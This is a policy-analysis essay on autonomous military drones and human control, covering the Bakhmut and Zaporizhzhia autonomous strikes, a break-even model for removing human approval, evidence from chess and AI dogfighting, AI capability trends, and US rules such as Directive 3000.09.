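One person can also authorise an attack by a group of drones. *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті* (izvestia.kiev.ua), citing The Telegraph, describes a British test in Wales in which eight quadcopters took off by themselves. Two flew ahead as scouts while the others tracked targets representing an armoured column. The group then requested permission from an operator and carried out a simulated bombing run. In Ukraine, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building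 a battery of 64 interceptors that will require humans only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Neither project has yet shown what it can do against an enemy who is jamming it and shooting back.

When many drones attack together, as with a single weapon, a human is in the loop only if the operator picks out the target, such as a column already in view, rather than naming a class of vehicles for the drones to find. A force can therefore send many drones at a concentrated target and still keep a human in the loop. Removing the human helps when the targets are scattered and the force wants to hit them all within a few minutes, faster than its people could look at each one. This would be valuable at the start of an offensive, for example against many separate air-defence vehicles.

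### Exposing fewer people

Drone pilots have become targets. They usually work within a few kilometres or tens of kilometres of the enemy, and their antennas and transmissions can reveal where they are. Since 2024 an elite Russian drone unit called Rubicon has hunted them well behind the front line. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and that another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment. Attacks on drone pilots also contributed to a Ukrainian withdrawal in the Russian region of Kursk. The 70 per cent figure is one brigade's account of a terrible week and not a normal rate of loss, but a brigade that relies on drones can do very little after losing that many operators.

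Ukraine has trouble replacing these people. The same article puts front-line units at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, with some as low as 30 per cent. When Fedorov took office, he disclosed that 200,000 soldiers had left their units without permission and that two million men were evading mobilisation. A wounded soldier may wait one to three days for evacuation, so soldiers can lose a limb or die from injuries that were once treatable. Russia has more men, so Ukraine has the stronger reason to replace soldiers with machines.

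A machine can replace a soldier at the front while a human still makes the decisions. Fedorov's near-term goal was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country. In late 2025, armed ground robots held Ukrainian front-line positions for 45 days while soldiers controlled them from safer places. In 2026, Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, and that such robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) points out that "unmanned" does not mean autonomous. In a comparable operation near Kharkiv in December 2024, people steered the robots by remote control.

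Remote control therefore provides much of the protection. Its weakness is again the link, because a pilot in Lviv depends on a longer chain of connections than a pilot in a trench, and the enemy can break it at any point. A crew with autonomous drones could launch them and leave at once, instead of transmitting from the same cellar for half an hour. A force would also need fewer pilots. But even if no person had to approve a strike, somebody would still have to carry the drones forward, arm them and launch them, just as somebody had to reload the robots every 48 hours.

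### Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Despite pressure to remove humans, people still choose the targets of nearly all the strikes for which there is evidence. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, describes current systems as having "task-level autonomy", meaning that software tracks, navigates or steers but does not run the whole attack. Three well-known reports describe attacks on people or civilian sites in which the human may have been absent.

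The earliest claimed autonomous attack was in Libya. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo there, described attacks a year earlier on retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munition among the weapons and wrote that weapons of this kind could attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not describe a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 had chosen a person, or report any deaths from such a strike. People who call Libya the first autonomous killing infer it from what the weapon could supposedly do. The manufacturer denied that it could attack without an operator's command.

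Haftar's troops had no training against such weapons, and the panel found that they usually fled in disorder. But remotely piloted armed drones were attacking them at the same time, so the panel's account doesn't show whether autonomy contributed to the retreat.

The Ukrainian case is described in more detail, but the account comes almost entirely from one man, Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry and the maker of the planned interceptor battery. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) records that New Scientist published his account of a test two years earlier on 10 June 2026. He said that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator Mode", with orders to attack whatever they found in a set area. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian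 soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the drones had no video feed or other connection, so nobody watched the attack. The team checked the results afterwards with piloted drones and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Only the dead soldiers and the truck were observed; the drones' role is inferred. That inference is reasonable because ten armed drones had just flown there, but this was one of the most heavily shelled parts of the front, so shelling could also have been the cause. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

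The military result was modest. By CSIS's figures, ten drones with terminal guidance would hit seven or eight targets that pilots had picked out. Here ten drones hit three at most, or one if the soldiers were in the truck. The comparison is rough, since there may have been little else in the area to hit, and one small test of 2024 software is weak evidence about later versions. Still, the comparison suggests that finding a target was harder for the drones than flying into one.

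Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, and there is no public sign that Ukraine extended it. One academic who spoke to New Scientist took the attack as evidence that keeping a human in the loop works better in battle. That may be right, but policy could explain the halt just as well, because Ukraine prohibits fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Ukraine was still experimenting in July 2026, when Fedorov said its forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from those tests are publicly known.

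In the third attack, on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times first reported the story in August, relying on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who had examined wreckage. Other outlets then relayed it, including The Insider in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that the drone's small computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets, so export controls did not keep it out of the weapon.

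Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence in most detail. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The wreckage contained cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Experts who read the software reported that it showed which kinds of object the drones had learned to recognise and attack. The investigators inferred from this that an operator had sent the drone to the petrol station and that the drone had selected a propane tank by itself. The New York Times photographed the remains of two similar drones, but its article did not show the one that killed the three people. The evidence that no human controlled the drone in flight is strong, because a drone without an antenna cannot receive commands. The evidence about what the fatal drone was aiming at is weaker, and all of it comes from one side in the war.

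The machine's choice also appears to have been narrow. If the investigators are right, a person chose the petrol station and software chose a tank within it, which is close to terminal guidance. The important difference is that nobody could look through the camera and call off the attack when people appeared. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. He argues that the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim. A human pilot might also have hit the building, and a cruel one might have attacked despite seeing people there.

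No military benefit from this strike is known. The drone is not reported to have destroyed the tank, and the ICRC wants autonomous weapons limited to targets that are military by nature, which a petrol station is not. Several other drones in the attack failed to explode. Ukraine says that Russia has tested such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May and launched them in waves. The repeated launches suggest that Russian commanders hope the drones will prove useful, but they are weaker evidence of success, because Russia may be willing to lose cheap drones while it learns.

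### Wrong targets and unseen results

Recognition software identifies objects by shape, which doesn't show whose side they are on. One Ukrainian system described in CSIS's report can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries and tanks. But soldiers on both sides ride in civilian cars, and both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. A human pilot, though, may know that a friendly patrol is due on the road, or that the minivan on it was carrying a family an hour ago. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expects operators to keep guiding drones to the right area for some years.

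Autonomous weapons are easier to use where everything that moves belongs to the enemy. Parts of the Ukrainian front come close to this, because civilians have left and few people risk driving there. But front lines shift, wounded soldiers crawl back, and troops try to surrender. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who had seen only drones before he gave himself up. A drone that attacks everything in its area would give such a soldier no way to surrender, and the attacker would lose prisoners and the information they carry.

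The enemy can also deceive the software. CSIS's interviewees believe that AI can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but say engineers must keep retraining it as the enemy adapts. In Zaporizhzhia, residents have begun hanging plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks so that drones won't recognise them, according to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. Nobody has published evidence on whether this works. If it does, the sheets would fool every drone running the same software, at least until someone updated it. Decoys fool pilots too, but a pilot who has wasted a drone on a wooden gun can warn other pilots within minutes.

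A force that gives up the radio link to its weapons also loses its view of the strike. According to Small Wars Journal, such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to establish whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible, and easy to deny that anything went wrong. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks it may be impossible to verify what the drone detected. It is also harder for engineers to improve the software, because they need to know which strikes failed.

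A force that cannot see the results of its strikes also uses more drones. Suppose that each drone has a 75 per cent chance of hitting, that misses are independent, and that a commander wants to be at least 95 per cent sure of destroying a target. Two drones give 94 per cent, so a commander who cannot see the result has to send three every time. A commander who can see it sends one drone and then another only after a miss, up to the same maximum of three, and uses 1.3 on average. Blind strikes would thus use more than twice as many drones, which cancels much of the saving from better guidance. Sending a piloted drone to look afterwards, as the Ukrainian team did, avoids the waste but again requires a radio link and a pilot.

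## How long is the human's contribution likely to outweigh its cost?

Keeping a human in the loop makes military sense as long as the errors that person prevents would hurt a force more than losing strikes to jamming and delay does. Both effects change as machines improve, so a force with good reason to keep its operators in 2026 may no longer have one in 2036.

### A break-even rule

Take a single sortie, meaning one flight by one armed drone. With a human in the loop, the attack can go ahead only if the radio link holds, which has probability a. If it does hold, the drone destroys its target with probability q_H. An autonomous drone needs no link and succeeds with probability q_A. Either kind of sortie can also end in a grave error, such as an attack on civilians or friendly troops. Let e_H be the rate of such errors per drone launched with a human in the loop, and e_A the rate without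 one. If destroying the target is worth V and a grave error costs C, the expected values of the two sorties are:

with the human: a·q_H·V − e_H·C

without the human: q_A·V − e_A·C

Subtracting one from the other and dividing by V shows that removal pays when

q_A − a·q_H > (e_A − e_H)·C/V

The left side is the number of extra targets destroyed per sortie when the human is removed. The right side is the number of extra errors, converted to an equivalent number of targets.

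Suppose, using invented numbers, that the link holds 40 per cent of the time (a = 0.4), q_H is 0.7, q_A is 0.5, e_A is 0.10 and e_H is 0.02. Removing human control then destroys 0.5 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.22 more targets per sortie and adds 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 grave errors. The state gains from removal as long as it gives one grave error less weight than 0.22 ÷ 0.08 = 2.75 destroyed targets. If the link holds 90 per cent of the time, the state never gains from removal, because the human-controlled drone destroys more targets per sortie (0.63 against 0.5) and makes fewer errors.

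In the table, the human's figures stay fixed while the machine's improve. Each entry is the largest number of targets a state could be willing to give up to avoid one error and still gain by removing the human.

| Autonomous drone (invented figures) | Link holds 40 per cent of the time | Link holds 90 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hits 0.5, errors 0.10 | 2.75 | never pays |
| Hits 0.7, errors 0.10 | 5.25 | 0.9 |
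| Hits 0.5, errors 0.04 | 11 | never pays |
| Hits 0.7, errors 0.04 | 21 | 3.5 |
| Hits 0.7, errors 0.02 | always pays | always pays |

With the poor link, raising the machine's hit rate from 0.5 to 0.7 roughly doubles the harm per grave error (C) that a force can tolerate and still gain by removing the human. Cutting the machine's error rate from 0.10 to 0.04 quadruples it. Once the machine makes no more grave errors than the human, C no longer matters, and the force gains by removing the human if the machine hits more often. A force can delay the point at which it would gain by relying less on radio, using fibre-optic cable or terminal guidance.

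The rule also gives a rough idea of how fast things could change. If the machine's error rate starts at 0.10 and halves at regular intervals, it needs 2.3 halvings to reach the human's 0.02. That takes less than five years if each halving takes two years, and about 23 years if each takes ten. Phalanx has been in service for twice the longer period. Even slow progress would therefore be enough for the machine to match the human within a weapon's lifetime, unless progress stalls or the human gets better too.

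### Human–computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that outperform them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but human help kept improving computers' play for years afterwards. Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" tournaments, open to humans, programs and mixed teams. In the mixed teams, which players called centaurs, the human made the final decision. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that centaurs consistently took first place, although the programs were already stronger than any human.

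This result is better than the average for human–AI pairs in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Freestyle players had an hour or more for each game, and they said they knew their programs' strengths and weaknesses. But their lead over computers playing alone may have been narrow. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle players had 42 of the 50 highest rates of agreement with the moves Stockfish rated best, but slightly fewer than half of the best results by average error size.

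In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had reached a superhuman level at chess within 24 hours by playing against itself. *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, declared that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to teams of humans and programs, which was premature for slow chess. In correspondence chess, players may use any program and think about a move for days. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes beating the reigning Russian correspondence champion in a 2017 event with a move that people and programs had overlooked because it appears at first to lose a piece.

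Such wins nearly disappeared once strong neural-network programs became widely available. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship, which finished in 2022, with two wins and fourteen draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) sets those games aside and finds one ordinary win in the remaining 120. The draws leave very little for a human to contribute, but they don't prove that the humans contributed nothing, because perfect players might also draw every game.

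People had also helped by deciding which program to trust when two programs disagreed. By 2024 a program could do this too, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). After Deep Blue's victory, human help remained useful for at least a decade at tournament speed and for more than twenty years in correspondence play. If war followed the same pattern, people would first stop being useful in the decisions that allow them the least time.

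Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment suggests why the contribution faded. They simulated a centaur by pairing Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur play, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. A win counted as one point and a draw as half. With partners of similar strength, Maia alone averaged 0.40 points per game and Leela alone 0.35, while the pair averaged 0.54 with the best realistic manager. The researchers then paired Maia with much stronger versions of Leela, and eventually no realistic manager could make the pair better than Leela alone.

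Yet an "oracle" that played out the consequences of both moves before choosing still found considerable gains. Maia still occasionally suggested the better move, but the ordinary managers couldn't tell when. An officer supervising a much better targeting system could end up in the same position. The officer might sometimes be right when the system is wrong and still do harm overall by overruling it, unless information the system lacks, such as news of a local truce, shows when the officer knows better.

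### AI in air combat

A pilot in a dogfight has far less time to decide than a chess player. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a competition between AI programs flying simulated F-16s at close range. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) records that eight teams had spent less than a year developing their programs, and that the winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

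The contest favored Heron's program. The aircraft could use only their nose cannon, and Aviation Today (2020) points out that the program had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in combat. It might also have been exploiting a quirk of the simulator (The Next Web, 2020).

Flights in real aircraft have since answered some of these objections. In 2023 AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against crewed F-16s over California. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Kohler gives no score, so the flights are better evidence that AI can dogfight safely than that it wins.

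Modern fighters mostly fight at long range, with missiles. In May and June 2025 Centaur, an AI program made by the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E and, by the third flight, faced a crewed Gripen. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when its pilot should fire simulated weapons. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) quotes a test pilot at Saab, which builds the Gripen. He thinks some pilots could still beat such an opponent but expects that to "change fast". Saab has a commercial interest in the aircraft, and three flights are a small sample.

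American tests have also moved beyond simulated sensors. In April 2026 the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, using live infrared data to find and approach a real T-38 jet, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). By July AI was flying a converted standard F-16, with a pilot aboard who could take over by flipping a switch. The general running that programme told DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust combat AI in the confusion of war.

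In six years, AI went from flying in a simulator with perfect information to flying real jets that rely on their own sensors. The trials are evidence that q_A in the break-even rule is rising. They provide little evidence about e_A, because people had chosen the opponent in advance and an airliner was unlikely to enter the test range. The trials barely tested identification, which is where the Vincennes and Patriot crews failed.

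Frank Kendall, the US air force secretary until January 2025, said of combat at this speed, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, quote him in support of letting machines make lethal decisions. But Kendall went on to accept human supervision, and he was warning about trying to intervene once the fight has begun. A pilot who decides whether to start the fight and leaves the flying to software loses little of the speed that concerned Kendall.

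### Checkable and open-ended tasks

General-purpose AI is improving faster than the fighter programs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

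AI is also speeding up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down.

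Nearly all of this progress is on tasks whose results a computer can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones, and expect organisations to limit the effects of AI more than its capabilities do. The gap is partly due to training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and so works best where results can be scored immediately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks that are hard to verify.

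METR's update contains evidence for this view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models had improved on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap is better understood as a lag than as a permanent limit.

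Results from ordinary work fall between the two pictures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents succeeded in 46 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent seven months earlier. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He has a point about current ability, since a model with a 27-hour horizon on a test might be expected to manage most three-hour jobs. The trend is less comforting for anyone relying on human superiority, because a success rate that doubles in seven months will not stay this low for decades.

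Armed forces could also take years to put better AI into weapons, because the software has to run on a small computer inside a drone, and they have to test it, buy it and train crews to use it. But Helsing's program flew in a Gripen only six months after preparation for the flights began, and armies at war have strong reasons to hurry.

### Why war is harder than chess

In 2018 the writer Gwern predicted that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years before the human became a liability. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) records the prediction and one reply, which was that nobody can generalise so easily from games with limited options in which both players see everything. War offers more options than chess, and neither side sees everything.

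Unlike chess players, armies can hide or disguise their forces. They keep changing their decoys and camouflage, so an error rate measured today may be wrong in six months. Deception is a reason to keep humans involved only where people see through it better, or adapt to it sooner, than software does.

Machines also have much less to learn from when a decision depends on how people behave or is rarely made. AlphaZero could play as many games against itself as it needed, because its training games used the real rules. Helsing's program similarly gained the equivalent of about 50 years of flying experience in a few hours of simulation. A simulator can reproduce a missile's flight quite well, since the physics is known, but nobody has a reliable simulator of how villagers behave when soldiers arrive. Real experience is plentiful only for small decisions. An army that launches thousands of drones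 a day collects many recordings of final approaches, while its generals may plan one major offensive a year. On this reasoning, machines should overtake people first in steering, then in choosing targets, and last in running a campaign.

Finally, war lacks the agreed score that chess has. Software can count hits, but people may dispute for years whether a hit brought victory closer, and no formula settles how many civilian deaths would be excessive. Training a system to maximise hits will make it better at hitting targets, but won't necessarily make it better at winning the war or limiting civilian deaths. The break-even rule has a similar problem, because V and C are judgements, and two honest generals could choose very different figures for them.

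Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists features, which METR acknowledges, that make METR's original tasks easier than real work. A computer can score them all, none involves a rival, and few punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. A battle differs in all these respects. METR's time horizon is also the task length at which a model fails half the time, and Witkin notes that the horizon for 80 per cent success is much shorter. A commander worried about bombing a school needs a success rate closer to 98 or 99 per cent.

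Even if a machine were this reliable, it would be hard to verify. If an autonomous drone makes no grave error in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). Showing that the rate is below 2 per cent therefore takes about 150 error-free trials, and showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. The trials would also have to resemble the next battle, and the enemy will have good reason to make that battle different. By contrast, a few dozen flights are enough to distinguish a 75 per cent hit rate from a 30 per cent one. A force may therefore know q_A quite well but only be guessing at e_A when it decides whether to remove the human. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is also partly about whether today's models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

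Hill and Gerras reply that people also cope badly with war. They tire, forget and panic, and in a fast battle they take shortcuts that undermine the system they are supposed to supervise. This is fair, because the break-even rule depends on the difference between e_A and e_H, and a poor machine can still be better than an exhausted crew. Hill and Gerras are also confident that no inherent limit will keep machines below human performance, and they want armed forces to test this rigorously in complex, uncertain scenarios. Such tests would be useful, though they are least informative about rare disasters.

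The human's military advantage will probably end at very different times for different tasks. In combat between uncrewed aircraft it may be gone within ten years, since the machine is already good, the targets are machines and seconds matter. Against vehicles in a battle zone emptied of civilians, how long it lasts depends more on jamming than on how intelligent the machine is. Among civilians, a careful reviewer with fresh information could stay worth having for decades, partly because it is so hard to show that a machine is safe there. A breakthrough in open-ended judgement would invalidate all of these guesses, and the AI Futures Project's forecast makes such a breakthrough hard to rule out.

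### Which state would remove the human first?

States with the same machines can get different results from the break-even rule because they differ in their supply of operators and in how much they value hitting a target or avoiding an error.

A shortage of soldiers has much the same effect as a bad link. Suppose a force has links that hold 90 per cent of the time but pilots for only half its drones, so only 45 per cent of the drones can make a human-controlled attack. With the first set of invented numbers, removing human control is worthwhile as long as an error does less harm than the value of about two targets, whereas it was never worthwhile when every drone had a pilot. A war for survival raises V instead. A government that expects its capital to fall may accept an atrocity that would end a distant intervention.

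Ukraine is under both pressures, and The Cipher Brief says its ultimate goal is full drone autonomy. Some advocates there and elsewhere consider it a moral duty to replace soldiers with machines where the technology allows. Yet Ukraine still prohibits fully autonomous final-stage attacks on people. One reason may be that it depends on foreign money and weapons, and a massacre by one of its drones could put both at risk. For Ukraine, both C and V are high.

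Hill and Gerras expect Russia and China to push hardest for autonomous military systems, partly because their working-age populations are shrinking and partly because they fear American technology. They add a reason specific to authoritarian governments. Since machines do not join coups, a ruler who distrusts his soldiers may want to rely on fewer of them.

That last argument is a better reason for an autocrat to want uncrewed weapons than autonomous ones, because remote control also reduces the number of armed men near the palace. A ruler who fears losing command has reason to require more approvals from the top, since a weapon that needs no permission can be used by whoever activates it or rewrites its software. One disloyal officer with a thousand such drones could do what once took a regiment. But an order from the capital depends on a long communications link that an enemy can cut. An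 autocrat might therefore automate weapons at the front and keep those near the capital under his personal control.

The stronger reason to expect an autocracy to remove human control early is that a government with no free press or competitive elections may give little weight to errors that kill foreign civilians. If C is close to zero, removal is worthwhile as soon as it produces more hits, even if the machine makes many errors. Russia also has heavy losses and an enemy that jams its drones every day, and it already appears to have sent drones without a link against Zaporizhzhia. China has an ageing population too, but it is not fighting a war and can wait for better machines. The United States has less trouble with manpower, though a war in the western Pacific would stretch its links over great distances. Russia looks the most likely of the three to remove human control first.

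### The chance that no state does it

If ten states each have a one per cent chance per year of removing the human, and they act independently, the chance that all ten hold back for 30 years is only about 5 per cent. In general, the chance that n such states all hold back for t years is (1 − p)ⁿᵗ, where p is each state's yearly chance of removing the human. At the other extreme, if all ten respond to the same events and move together, they behave like a single state and the chance is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. The table adds further cases, all with invented probabilities.

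| Ten states over 30 years | Chance that none has removed the human |
|---|---|
| Independent, 1 per cent a year each | 5 per cent |
| All move together, 1 per cent a year | 74 per cent |
| Independent, 0.1 per cent a year each | 74 per cent |
| Independent, one state at 5 per cent a year and nine at 0.1 per cent | 16 per cent |
| All move together, 1 per cent in the first year and a tenth more each year | 18 per cent |

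For ten independent states to have a 90 per cent chance of all keeping human control for 30 years, each state's yearly chance of removing it would have to be about one in 2,800. Few political predictions deserve that much confidence. The case with one risky state is more realistic than the case with ten equal ones, and in it the nine cautious governments barely matter. Without the risky state, the chance that all nine would keep human control is 76 per cent. Persuading the risky state would do more good than making the other nine more careful.

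A constant yearly chance is also too optimistic if machines keep improving. In the last row, the chance rises from one per cent in the first year to about 16 per cent in the thirtieth, which lowers the odds from 74 to 18 per cent even though the states move together.

Real governments' decisions are partly linked, because they read the same research and watch the same wars. A disastrous malfunction could frighten all of them at once, and a spectacular success could tempt all of them. If all ten states moved together, it would be more likely that everyone held back, but if one abandoned restraint, the others would too.

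## What have states promised, and how firm are the promises?

Whether a state removes human control depends partly on what it has promised and what it would lose by breaking that promise. No major military power has bound itself by law to keep a human in the loop for every strike. Governments have instead issued directives, policy papers and joint declarations. Most of these leave room for autonomous weapons, and one minister acting alone could replace many of them.

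### The United States

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is no requirement to keep a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often describe the rule that way.

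The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that in 2018 the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. Commanders can exercise human judgement without controlling the weapon in flight, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it, with due care and within the law. A commander who released a radar-hunting munition over an empty coast could therefore comply even if nobody approved the strike itself.

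The directive restrains the Pentagon mainly through procedure. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, each time with a third senior official. Testers must show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get the operator's input. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", when the temptation to remove the human is greatest.

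Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since demanded notice of every waiver and yearly reports until 2029 on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Some legislators may therefore know more than the public.

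In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's report. A new chapter describes a shift from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also suggests that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require American forces "to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

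A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Strictly speaking, this is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine is about the future. The official did not explain which decisions count as critical.

### The order to rewrite the directive

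On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December no new version is publicly known, so the latest available text is from 2023. The Pentagon may have met the deadline without publishing the update, since it did not publish its April doctrine either. By law it must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days.

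The memorandum gives some idea of what a new directive might contain. The White House wants military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop can do that, and although commanders would remain accountable, nothing in the memorandum requires a person to approve each strike. The memorandum also rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, which contained the rule on keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

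The directive's yearly review may matter more than its wording. The Pentagon took a decade to revise the first version. The new schedule is meant to keep pace with AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, and regular revision could tighten the rules after an accident as well as loosen them. But the policy on who may fire a weapon could now change many times while that weapon is in service. In a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or curtailed operators' ability to exercise judgement.

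Congress could make the promise firmer by putting it into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would do so (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

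Keeping a human on the loop would satisfy these conditions. A drone hunting for targets beyond radio range might not satisfy them, because nobody could stop it, and this is the kind of weapon where a state gains most by removing human control. If courts and Pentagon lawyers agree that such a drone fails the conditions, the bill would be a real restraint. Yet the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the House version leaves more to the department's discretion.

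The bill may not survive. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate and has not returned to the bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both versions lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agrees on a final text first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate committee used as the basis for its text, is in line to chair that committee. The rules could therefore return, although a president could veto them.

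The Pentagon already falls short of some of its own guidance on AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, of officials from ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

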